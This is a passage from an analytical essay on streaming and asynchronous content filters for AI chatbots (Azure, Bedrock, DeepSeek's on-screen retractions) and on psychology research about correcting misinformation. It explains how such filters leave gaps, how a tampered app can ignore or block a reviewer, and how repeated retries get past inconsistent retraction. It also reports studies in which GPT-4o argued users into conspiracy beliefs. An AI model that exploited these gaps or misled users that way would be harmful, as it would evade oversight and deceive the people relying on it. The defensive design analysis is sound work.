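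In the "Hey Jude" sample, the first annotation reports no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. The second covers exactly the same text, reports a match with protected material and ends the answer. By then Azure had sent at least 991 characters of the answer, and check_offset was still 65. An app that took the first annotation as a pass would have been wrong as soon as the next message arrived, so a developer has to treat a favourable annotation as provisional. Even check_offset doesn't rule out later flags on earlier text, because Microsoft defines it as a lower bound on where later annotations end and sets no limit on where they begin.

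Converting the offsets into screen positions also takes some care. The "Hey Jude" request has 33 characters but its answer begins at offset 65, and "What is color?" has 14 but its answer begins at 44. The extra 30 or so characters are presumably formatting that the service adds around the request. Microsoft calls the offsets "low-granularity". In the "Hey Jude" sample they start at the first character of the answer, so an app that followed them would delete everything the user had seen rather than just a bad sentence.

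Some of this delay probably comes from the task rather than from slow computers. Zarfati (2023) explained in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that the detector looks for sequences of tokens that also appear in an index of known texts. A few words of a song could come from almost anywhere, so the detector has to wait for more text, however fast the server is. A blocking filter also has to wait, but it keeps the text hidden in the meantime.

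### How much text fits into 1,000 characters

Microsoft guarantees that the signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the content that broke the rules. If an English word takes six characters, including the space after it, that is about 167 words, or 42 seconds of reading at four words a second. The 991 characters in the "Hey Jude" sample come to about 165 words. The 150-word answer used as an example earlier would have about 900 characters, so Azure could deliver all of it before sending the signal and still meet the guarantee.

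The exposure window is usually shorter than 42 seconds, because models write faster than people read. How much shorter depends on the model:

| Writing speed | Time to write 1,000 characters | Words a steady reader has read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words a second | 33 s | 133 |
| 15 words a second | 11 s | 44 |
| 50 words a second | 3.3 s | 13 |

A character limit therefore protects steady readers better when the model is fast. Skimmers get no extra protection, because they have all 167 words in front of them in every row. The effect also depends on the language. Most Chinese words take one or two characters, so the same limit lets through several times more words in Chinese than in English. Chinese is one of the eight languages for which Microsoft specifically trained and tested its main filters.

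The 1,000 characters are a maximum, and Microsoft says it sends the signal as soon as it has one. In the "What is color?" sample, the first annotation covers only about 26 words. The samples don't record when each message arrived, so we can't use them to work out the usual delay in seconds.

Short answers are again the hardest case, because a harmful 25-character reply ends long before the limit has any effect. A guaranteed limit in seconds would be more useful for such replies, but Microsoft doesn't offer one.

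If the filters are down or can't finish in time, Azure completes the request without filtering and includes an error message that the app has to look for. The documentation doesn't limit this behavior to the asynchronous mode, so even blocking review on Azure can let unfiltered answers through unless the developer writes the app to withhold any answer that arrives with that error.

### Redaction and copyright

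When the filter flags harmful content, Azure stops sending text, but the partial passage stays on the screen unless the developer's app removes it. Microsoft strongly recommends that apps read the annotations and take further measures, such as redacting the content or showing the user safety information.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for apps that need maximum safety and compliance or can't remove text afterwards, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the Asynchronous Filter when low latency is critical, the app can redact text and has other safety controls, and the developer accepts late signals. Its examples are internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

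A phone assistant needs speed, like the second group, but otherwise looks more like the first because it serves the general public and people will ask it about medicines and money. By Microsoft's criteria, asynchronous review would suit it much better when it drafts a birthday message than when it checks a medicine dose.

Azure's streaming mode is part of a filter configuration, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes how to select a different configuration for each request, so the mode can vary within an app. A developer could use the slower mode for questions that mention a medicine, but the app would first have to recognise them.

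When Zarfati announced the feature in November 2023, Microsoft offered it only to "approved, trusted customers" with suitable uses, because harmful text might get through. It is now generally available to all customers. Microsoft's warning about harmful text has barely changed, so the wider release is weak evidence that the delay has become less of a problem. Microsoft may have decided that customers can judge the risk themselves.

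Microsoft does, however, state one consequence of the delay explicitly. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its models produce. According to *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, this commitment does not cover text that the asynchronous filter retroactively flags as protected material. It covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the licence that the filter cites. Both rules took effect on 21 May 2024.

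The general documentation says such material "may not be eligible", which is softer than the contract's wording. The contract makes no exception for a customer who redacts the text straight away. If a publisher made a claim over the lyrics in the "Hey Jude" sample, the customer would have to deal with it alone.

A late catch can be worse for the customer than a miss. If the filter misses a copied passage completely, this exclusion doesn't apply, and Microsoft may still defend a customer that has met the other conditions, whereas a late catch removes the cover. In the default mode, the filter would have kept a passage it recognised from reaching anyone. Microsoft therefore accepts some of the risk that its filter makes mistakes, but the customer bears the risk created by choosing not to wait for the filter.

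Liability for copyright infringement is unusually easy to divide up in a contract, because money can largely compensate the owner. There is no equivalent commitment to withdraw when a user reads encouragement to self-harm 11 seconds before the filter flags it.

### What Bedrock leaves out

Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for its Guardrails filter. In the default synchronous mode, Guardrails buffers one or more chunks of the answer and checks them before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. Once it finds inappropriate content, it blocks the later chunks, but the user already has the earlier ones.

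For this mode, AWS describes no equivalent of Azure's offsets, gives no maximum delay, and doesn't ask developers to remove what the user has seen. A developer can still clear the screen when the answer stops, but would have to decide how much to delete without a marked range. This may not matter much, because Azure's ranges are so coarse that developers would probably delete the whole answer on either service.

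The synchronous mode protects users better because it scans every chunk before sending it, so they see nothing unscanned. AWS says this "provides better accuracy", which is confusing because timing alone doesn't make a classifier better at recognising harmful text.

The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Suppose a company's support chatbot is about to give a user another customer's phone number. Masking would replace the number with a placeholder and let the rest of the answer through, which is much less disruptive than withholding the whole answer. But masking has to happen before delivery, and in asynchronous mode the user has already received the number. An app could cover it up a second later, but that would help only if the user hadn't noticed it. Personal data is one of the clearest cases for blocking review, because a leak does harm as soon as someone reads it.

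As on Azure, the developer can choose the mode for each request. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists the two values as "sync" and "async". A company could use asynchronous mode for general questions and switch to synchronous mode whenever the chatbot has opened a customer's records.

OpenAI offers developers the same trade-off in a set of safety checks. Its *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, and warns that content that breaks the rules "may briefly appear". The checks on the request still run before the model's output reaches the user. All three companies make blocking the default, which suggests they regard showing unchecked text as an exception that a developer has to justify.

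### How much waiting the asynchronous modes save

Microsoft says the Asynchronous Filter adds no delay for content safety, but it doesn't say how much delay the default adds. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* says only that filtering increases latency, and suggests developers with lower-risk uses might explore turning the filters off. No controlled, independent measurement of the time saved seems to be public, and the available evidence comes from developers' forums.

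In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using Azure logged when each message arrived and found an 18.3-second gap between the first and the second. The third came two milliseconds after the second, and the rest of the answer followed immediately. After switching to the asynchronous filter, the developer reported that the model responded at "lightning speed", but gave no new timings.

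The first message in the log had a creation time of zero, and in Microsoft's samples the messages with that value contain filter results and no text. The developer was therefore probably waiting for the first word of the answer, and the 18.3 seconds include the time the model took to write the answer. Azure seems to have held back nearly all of a long answer and released it at once. If so, the asynchronous filter made the first word appear much sooner but may have barely changed when the last one arrived. A single developer's log also can't rule out other causes, such as a busy server.

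Other developers have also had text arrive slowly and in big chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, from the documentation of a toolkit for building AI apps, lists the Asynchronous Filter among the fixes that developers have reported. It also suggests smoothStream, a function that evens out the display. If users mainly complain that the text jumps, this may satisfy them without showing them anything unchecked.

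A contributor to *How does Azure gpt vs Open AI gpt has such latency difference?*, a thread on a forum for developers of voice apps, estimated that Azure's default filtering adds 100 to 300 milliseconds before the first token, but the thread includes no measurement to support this. The delay in the forum log is at least 60 times longer, so the two figures can't both be typical. The lower figure is plausible if the filter uses a short buffer and a fast classifier, and the higher one is plausible if the buffer holds nearly the whole answer.

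Buffer size therefore matters a great deal. Bedrock filters the output of its agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A model that writes 15 words a second produces 50 characters, or about eight words, in roughly half a second. If the check takes 0.3 seconds, the first text appears after about 0.9 seconds. The user needs two seconds to read it, and the next piece is ready before they finish. With these numbers, showing the text before the check would save less than a second per answer.

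Small buffers require more checks. A 900-character answer needs 18 checks at 50 characters, compared with two at 500. Fifty characters is also only about eight words, which gives the filter very little context and would not be enough to recognise most copied songs. But a developer who finds blocking review too slow should probably try a smaller buffer, where the service allows it, before giving up on checking text in advance.

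The asynchronous mode may have its own faults. On Microsoft's question forum, Eley (2024) reported a problem with a custom filter in this mode. A volunteer guessed that the problem lay in how the filter interacted with streaming and with Azure's search service.

### Moving the model onto the phone

A developer could build a version of this for a local model with existing services. AWS's *Implement model-independent safety measures with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes ApplyGuardrail, an interface that checks requests to and responses from models running outside Bedrock, including models the developer hosts. The filter could stay the same, but the app would have to send the local model's text to Amazon and act on the result.

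In the cloud, the filter can stop the answer directly. Someone who tampers with an app that uses Azure can keep the first 1,000 characters, but can't recover text that Azure never sent. On a phone, the local model can write the whole answer without the server's help. The server can only send a verdict and rely on the app to stop the model and clear the screen. A determined user can change the app to ignore verdicts, or block its connection to the reviewer.

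Most people won't do that, so ordinary failures will matter more for them. The phone may lose its connection, the operating system may suspend the app when the user switches away from it, or an old version of the app may not support a new kind of verdict. In each case the answer stays on the screen even though the server has flagged it. The app should therefore send a confirmation once it has carried out the verdict, and the server should treat a missing confirmation as a failure.

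Azure can also make its 1,000-character promise because it controls both the stream and the filter. The operator of a server-side reviewer can promise to judge text quickly once it arrives, but can't control how much more the local model has generated by then. The app would have to enforce such a limit itself, by pausing the model whenever too much unreviewed text has built up.

In the earlier example, the model wrote 15 words a second, the reviewer checked blocks of 30 words, and each verdict took 1.5 seconds, so the unreviewed text never exceeded about 53 words, or 315 characters. A 60-word limit on unreviewed text would therefore never pause the model while the network worked normally. If the connection dropped, the model would stop after 60 unreviewed words, and the app could ask the user whether to continue without checks. This limit is tighter than Azure's, but it works only as long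 as the app is intact.

Some existing software separates the model from the filter in nearly this way, though the model doesn't run on a phone. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway, a program that sits between an app and a model, which can collect 50 tokens of the model's answer at a time and send them to Amazon for checking. The gateway can still withhold text because the answer passes through it. On a phone, the app would have to withhold the text. By default, Kong's gateway checks only the request, which would miss most of a weak local model's mistakes, such as the bleach advice.

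Checking the request in advance is harder on a phone too. Azure finishes that check before any of the answer reaches the user, even in asynchronous mode. A local model that waited for the same check would lose much of its speed advantage to a network round trip before its first word. If it doesn't wait, it will start answering requests that a cloud service would have refused. The device would need its own small classifier to catch the obvious cases.

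The last difference is that the text has to be uploaded for review. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs in Amazon* (2024) shows that a request to ApplyGuardrail contains the text itself, labelled as input or output. When the model runs in Bedrock, the provider already has the text, so filtering it reveals little more. With a local model, the review is the only reason for the text to leave the phone. A 900-character answer is only about a kilobyte, but the upload may contain a question about an illness that the user chose a local model to keep private.

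## Chatbots that withdraw answers already on the screen

In January 2025, users of a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, saw it write full answers to political questions and then replace each one with a stock sentence. This was political censorship. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* explains that a 2023 Chinese regulation bans AI output that might incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image.

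The same mechanism could enforce any other rule, including one against telling people to mix bleach and vinegar. That makes DeepSeek a useful case for studying retraction, but it's also a reason to be wary of server-side review. A local model behaves much the same until its next update, but with a reviewer on a server, the provider, or a government with power over the provider, can change what a phone may display at any time.

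DeepSeek's model runs on the company's own servers, like the models behind the Azure and Bedrock filters. But its app has to remove text it has already displayed, as a phone assistant with a local model would.

### What people saw in early 2025

*DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 model began describing the 1989 massacre when asked about Tiananmen Square. The chatbot then deleted the text and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same after writing several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghur minority. CNN's *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship* (2025) described a detailed answer about Hong Kong that vanished while it was being generated or shortly afterwards.

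*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025) gives more precise timings from a test for the German broadcaster DW. In English, DeepSeek wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and deleted them seconds later. It deleted 677 words on the camps in Xinjiang after two seconds, and 800 words on Tibet within two seconds.

Li counted the two seconds from the end of the answer, so the text was visible for longer than that. At the 15 words a second assumed earlier, a model needs 44 seconds to write 662 words. If the answer disappears two seconds later, someone reading four words a second has already read about 184 words, or more than a quarter of it. DeepSeek's real speed may have been quite different, but with answers this long, the writing time almost certainly made up most of the exposure window.

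R1 also displays its reasoning before it answers. Talk With Rattan's *DeepSeek's A.I. Chatbot Awkwardly Navigates China's Censors* (2025) describes asking the model about China's pandemic restrictions. Its reasoning covered the public's exhaustion and the protests that helped end the restrictions. DeepSeek erased the answer just as it finished. A reviewer for a local model that displays its reasoning would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

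When the writer asked again, the chatbot gave a slightly less sensitive version. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* also found that DeepSeek sometimes withdrew its answer to a question and sometimes answered the same question immediately. Similar questions could also have different results. Li asked four more political questions about Taiwan in English and got long answers to all four, but only the answer about political parties disappeared.

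Some deletions came much earlier in the answer. Later in 2025, Reporters Without Borders asked the chatbot for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. It named several scientists, but the whole text vanished as soon as it started to write "Liu", the family name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, who won the peace prize in 2010.

If the filter was checking for names, it could act after a few letters. No similarly short string identifies the bleach advice, because a warning against the mixture uses most of the same words as a recommendation. A safety reviewer would usually need more of the answer, and so more time, to tell them apart.

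### Where five Chinese services block

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied these deletions in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each of five services every version five times, for 1,200 tests per service and 6,000 in total. An automated browser typed each question into a new chat, and the researchers compared what the server sent with what the browser finally displayed.

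The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. All of them could block a question before searching the web or answering (an input block), and could also block an answer after starting to send it (an output block). Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after the web search but before the answer, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped during the search. Only the output blocks resemble asynchronous review, because part of the answer has already left the server when the service decides to block it.

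| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Output blocks in 1,200 tests | Output blocks as a share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 396 | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 203 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 143 | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | about 58 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | fewer than 10 | 11% |

The figures for Qwen and Doubao are calculated from the percentages that Ablove and colleagues report. They describe DeepSeek's 143 blocks as input blocks, but this appears to be a mistake, since they also report that output blocks made up 62.2% of its 230 blocks, which is 143.

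The output blocks add up to about 800, or 13% of the tests. Before each one, the server had sent some or all of an answer to the user's device. The experts chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so the share for everyday questions would be far lower.

The withdrawn answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were, on average, nearly as long as their complete answers, while Kimi's were noticeably shorter. Baidu-Chat always sent the complete answer to the device, but the browser displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. For the user, Baidu's design is therefore closer to blocking review.

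Ablove and colleagues report that withdrawn answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were sometimes visible for a moment, but they don't report how often or for how long. Their study is strong evidence about what reached the device, but the journalists' accounts, though much less systematic, are better evidence about what people could read.

Some of the services also used warnings. Baidu-Chat sometimes left a sensitive answer on the screen and suggested changing the subject, and Qwen sometimes showed a brief pop-up about sensitive content without removing anything. These warnings are gentler than a retraction, but suggesting another subject doesn't help the user judge the answer.

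### Why the same question gets different verdicts

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. But only 29 of the 349 questions that Ablove and colleagues recorded as output-blocked, or about 8%, were blocked at the output stage every time.

Blocking probably varies mainly because the model writes a different answer each time and the output filter checks the answer. Ablove and colleagues found more consistent blocking when a question reliably produced a sensitive phrase. For example, DeepSeek had trouble answering "Who is the leader of China?" without naming Xi Jinping.

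Some of this inconsistency is desirable for safety, because the reviewer's verdict should depend on what the model wrote, even when the question is the same. If the local model recommends the bleach mixture the first time and warns against it the second, the reviewer should retract the first answer and pass the second.

Inconsistent withdrawal becomes a problem when the user wants the forbidden answer. DeepSeek's 143 output blocks appear to cover 70 questions, so on average it withdrew its answer to a question in about two of five runs. If each attempt has a 40% chance of retraction, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of three answers stays on the screen is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Some of the answers that remain will be milder, but a persistent user can keep trying.

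After a retraction, a phone assistant could switch to blocking review for a while, holding any further answers to that user on the same subject until the server has reviewed them. Everyone else would keep the faster service. If the connection dropped, the app could still enforce this by refusing to show another answer on that subject until the reviewer was available.

### How deletion attracts attention

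A user who sees an answer withdrawn learns that it existed and that someone objected to it. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes how DeepSeek responded to a question about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The chatbot began to write about the "Tank Man" photograph from the Tiananmen protests, then replaced the text with its stock sentence. A user recorded the screen and posted the video on Reddit, where others could watch the answer disappear.

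If the chatbot had refused from the start, the video would have been much duller, and the user wouldn't have known what the model was going to write. Users also learn from deletions to copy answers before reading them. Li ended the DW article by advising anyone using DeepSeek in English to save answers before they disappeared. Two seconds is enough to take a screenshot, so users who do this can keep most of what the reviewer later withdraws.

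These reports are weak evidence that deleting an answer makes people read or share it more. They appeared when DeepSeek was new and famous, and none compares withdrawn answers with similar answers that stayed up. People might pay less attention to retractions once they got used to them.

Retracting dangerous instructions can reveal which ones work. Suppose someone asks a local model how to make a poison and gets several answers, some of them nonsense. If the reviewer retracts only the answers that would work, the user can tell which ones those are. The reviewer could avoid this by retracting every answer on the subject, but it would then remove more harmless answers.

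### Whether it still happens in 2026

An October 2026 search found no test from 2026 of whether DeepSeek still withdraws answers this way. The latest test it found was by Reporters Without Borders in 2025. Ablove and colleagues published their paper in 2026, but their measurements date from March 2025. In their talk slides, they warn that the services may not keep sending censored text to users' devices in the long term.

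In a newer study reported by Euronews (2026), researchers asked Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, more than 100 political questions. The chatbots often refused to answer or repeated official positions. This suggests that the censorship continues, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek still displays an answer before deleting it.

Retraction was still in use in 2026, according to users of Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who had written fiction on the site for more than a year complained that its safety filter had changed. The filter used to stop an answer at the offending passage and leave the earlier text in place, but now the whole answer disappeared and the site displayed "Content blocked". A later post dated the change to around 10 or 11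 March.

### Losing good work

The complaint comes from one user, although several others in the thread described the same thing. One of them said that they had entered a prompt about a child eating ice cream with his mother in a café, and that the full answer appeared and then vanished behind a content warning. In *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, another user wrote that the site was blocking more than half of their responses, including harmless ones that disappeared a second after the model generated them.

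People with a grievance are more likely to post on a forum, so we can't use these threads to estimate how often the filter was wrong. Some of the stories also contained violence or romance, and the filter may have applied Google's rules correctly to a few of them. A staff member who replied to the first complaint hadn't seen the change and asked for a recording. In *Content blocked bug*, an apparent Google representative described the change as an update to the safety checks, so Google probably intended the filter to delete text, though it may not have intended to delete so much harmless text.

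The old behaviour disrupted writers much less, because they could rewrite the last few lines and continue. With the new one, a false alarm near the end of a long scene deletes all of it. Users also couldn't see which passage had caused the problem, so many generated the answer again, hoping it would pass. They reported that Google counted the deleted answers against their usage limits. With a local model, a false alarm would waste the user's time and battery.

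A reviewer should sometimes remove the whole response, including the text before the offending passage. This makes more sense for advice, because the first half of a set of instructions may already contain the dangerous step. In the bleach example, the mistake is the first word, "yes". For fiction, stopping at the offending passage makes more sense because the pages before it are usually still useful.

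The app could also hide a retracted answer and keep a copy, so that the user could ask for a second review and get the answer back if the first verdict was wrong. A determined user might find the hidden copy on a phone, which would be acceptable for a questionable scene in a novel but not for working instructions for a poison. Some way to reverse mistakes seems necessary, because even a fairly accurate reviewer can withdraw many good answers.

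### What a retraction still prevents

Despite these problems, retraction can prevent a good deal of harm. In the earlier calculation, a steady reader had read 184 words of the 662-word answer when it disappeared. Without the retraction, the reader could have read the other 478 words and reread, copied or forwarded the whole answer. Anyone else using the same device could have found it a week later.

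Some people will take a screenshot before an answer is withdrawn, but most probably don't record ordinary conversations. Retraction is therefore most useful for long answers that are hard to follow from memory after a few seconds' viewing, such as instructions with exact quantities and many steps.

Retraction is least useful for a short false claim. Someone who asks about mixing cleaning products and reads "yes, that mixture is fine" has the whole message, and removing it from the screen doesn't correct it. DeepSeek's stock sentence, "that's beyond my current scope", would make matters worse because it gives the reader no reason to think the answer was wrong. They might reasonably assume that the chatbot doesn't discuss cleaning products, and mix them anyway.

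DeepSeek's on-screen message is also too vague for users to tell whether the question was blocked, the answer was withdrawn, or the model itself refused, according to Ablove and colleagues. A safety reviewer should make clear which of these happened, because users may give up if they think the question was forbidden, but can look for a better answer if they learn that the first one was false.

### When the model runs outside the company's service

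DeepSeek also released versions of its models that people could run on their own computers. Meyer reported that the censorship was "far less consistent" in these versions. In *Fortune*'s tests on a MacBook Pro, a version with eight billion parameters answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had not done. It wouldn't say whether Xi had done anything bad, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

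The comparison is imperfect because the model changed as well as the filter. The laptop version was a much smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training an existing open model to imitate R1. However, Ablove and colleagues also note that the openly released models lack the blocking they found in the hosted services, and NBC News associated the censorship with DeepSeek's own app and website. The most likely explanation is that the deletions came from the company's service, while the refusals that remained on the laptop came from the model's training.

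In a phone assistant, the reviewer protects only people who use the local model through the provider's app. If the provider also publishes the model for anyone to download, other developers can build apps without a reviewer. A phone maker can keep more control by building the model into the operating system and letting apps reach it only through a system service. That service could carry out the reviewer's decisions itself.

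Even hosted services depended on software on the user's device to remove an answer. By the time DeepSeek blocked an answer, its server had usually sent most of it, and the company needed its app or web page to remove it from the screen. The provider of a local model would depend on the app to remove the whole answer.

Retraction works better when the user has no reason to resist it. Someone asking DeepSeek about Tiananmen wants the answer that the company is trying to remove, so they have a reason to record it or use the model elsewhere. But if a chatbot gives cleaning instructions that would produce chlorine gas, the user has no reason to interfere with a correction. Retraction is therefore much better suited to a local model's mistakes than to deliberate misuse. Preventing misuse requires the local model to refuse on its own or the app to hold the answer back until it has been reviewed.

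## Experiments on correcting what people have already read

If the local model recommends mixing bleach and vinegar and the reviewer withdraws the advice ten seconds later, the user's safety depends on whether the correction changes their mind before they act. Decades of psychology experiments, mostly using news stories, suggest that corrections usually reduce a false belief but seldom remove it completely, and that some of the improvement fades within weeks. There is much less evidence about people who act before the correction arrives.

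### The continued influence effect

People often keep using information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the classic experiment, in which participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer questions that require some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

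*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the comparison groups this design needs. One group gets no correction, and another never reads about the liquids. People who read the correction typically rely on the liquids less than those who got no correction, but often more than those who never read about the liquids. This remaining reliance occurs even among people who demonstrably remember the correction.

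The effect can also harm third parties. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a fictitious report that first blames a company's toxic waste for dead fish at a waterworks, then says there is no evidence against the company. Participants still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility.

On average, though, the remaining influence is small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation with a magnitude of .05, which was barely statistically significant (p = .045) and is equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person who had read a false claim and its correction, and another who had read neither, the first would rely on the claim more than the second about 53% of the time, compared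 with 50% if the correction worked perfectly.

This average may be too optimistic for a phone assistant. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. All three conditions would apply if an assistant that the user trusts repeated its mistake in several follow-up answers while the phone was offline and couldn't receive a correction, which may happen.

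Corrections also appear to work better on stories invented for experiments than on real-world misinformation. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found an average correlation of .35 between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less. The correlation was .48 for misinformation that researchers had invented and .14 for real-world misinformation. Squaring these two correlations shows that corrections explained about 23% of the variation in belief for the invented claims and 2% for the real ones.

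Corrections also wear off. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment in which some participants answered questions immediately and others after a delay. The correction's effect size, measured as partial eta squared (roughly, its share of the variation that other factors don't explain), was .49 immediately and .07 after the delay. The misinformation's effect also shrank, from .43 to .15, so people were partly just forgetting the whole story, but the correction's effect shrank more. An app could counter this by keeping the correction in the conversation's context, so that the local model repeats it whenever the user returns to the subject.

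### Labels before, during and after a headline

One well-known experiment seems to favour late review. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 1 to 4. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. The experiment's two versions had 2,683 participants in total.

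| When the tag appeared | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tags | Headlines misjudged a week later, true and false together |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 0.042 points higher (not significant) | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | 0.081 points lower | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 0.123 points lower | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues think that late tags work as feedback. Readers make a judgement, then learn whether it was right, and they remember the answer better if it surprises them.

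Everyone in the experiment read the false headlines, including the people who saw the tag first. The researchers had no group from whom they withheld those headlines, as a blocking review would withhold a bad answer from users. The results therefore don't show that a provider should let users read bad answers and correct them afterwards. Brashier and colleagues write that ideally people would not see misinformation, because a single exposure makes a false headline seem truer.

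Warning people about content in advance protects them less well than withholding it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that used a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The video still influenced viewers who had been warned beforehand that it was fake.

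Much of the advantage of late tags also came from the true headlines. For false headlines alone, the difference between showing the tag afterwards and showing it alongside could easily be due to chance (p = .154). A reviewer that flags only bad answers would give users no "true" tags, so it would lose most of this advantage. The app could put a tick beside every answer that passed, but harmful answers that the reviewer missed would get ticks too. Leaving out the ticks doesn't fully solve this, because people may assume that an answer without a warning has passed a check. Brashier and colleagues mention this problem for headlines, where it is called the implied truth effect.

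The effects are also modest, with a drop of 0.123 points equal to about 4% of the rating scale's range. And the participants had just judged each headline's accuracy, which people rarely do when they ask a phone how to clean a bathroom. Brashier and colleagues suggest that the advantage of late tags could shrink when people scroll without thinking.

The biggest difference is that a political headline doesn't require the reader to act within the next ten seconds. Someone about to mix the contents of two bottles may finish before the feedback arrives, even if they would have remembered it well.

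One finding does seem to carry over. For false claims, a tag shown just after the headline worked at least as well as one shown with it, so a few seconds' delay probably doesn't weaken a warning's effect on beliefs. This result doesn't extend to a verdict that arrives after a ten-hour flight. Brashier and colleagues speculate that a longer wait might help, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but the meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky suggests that it makes corrections less effective. The meta-analysis is probably the better guide, since it concerns misinformation directly.

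### When a chatbot was wrong

An October 2026 search of research archives found no experiment in which people got wrong or harmful advice from a chatbot and then a retraction while they were still deciding what to do. Several studies cover parts of this situation.

People often accept wrong answers from a model. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 9 of those cases. This trust does not need time to build up. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on the model's advice was already 83% on the first trial. A new user might therefore follow a local model's bad advice as readily as an experienced user would.

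*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) came closest to testing a corrected assistant. The study recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that slipped a common health myth into the conversation. The myths were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, one group got a correction from Drew, another from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the last from a web page.

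Belief in the myth fell by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when Dr. Kerry did it, and 2.61 with the web page. These drops are large, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Sen and Lee's conclusion that the methods worked equally well is a little strong, because the study had groups of 40 and could reliably detect only medium-sized differences. Their statistical tests also correspond to 102 participants instead of 120.

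The bigger weakness is that every group got a correction, so we can't tell how far the ratings would have fallen without one. The corrections were also much more elaborate than a warning label. The chatbots asked for the user's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the user to reflect. Someone in the middle of cleaning a bathroom might not stay for that conversation.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with more harmful material. In the first study, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its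 false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

A second study, with 814 participants and the ordinary GPT-4o, had similar results. Belief rose by 11.9 points after participants talked to the model, then fell by 15.4 points after the correction. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after the conversation, and dropped to 10% after the correction.

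This is good evidence that people can abandon a false belief soon after a chatbot has given it to them. But the conditions favored correction, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study and had the second conversation immediately, and the researchers measured belief straight afterwards. A phone user can dismiss a notification, and the experiments on delay suggest that some of the false belief would return.

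A generic warning is much less effective. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no measurable effect on how much they relied on the article in their reasoning.

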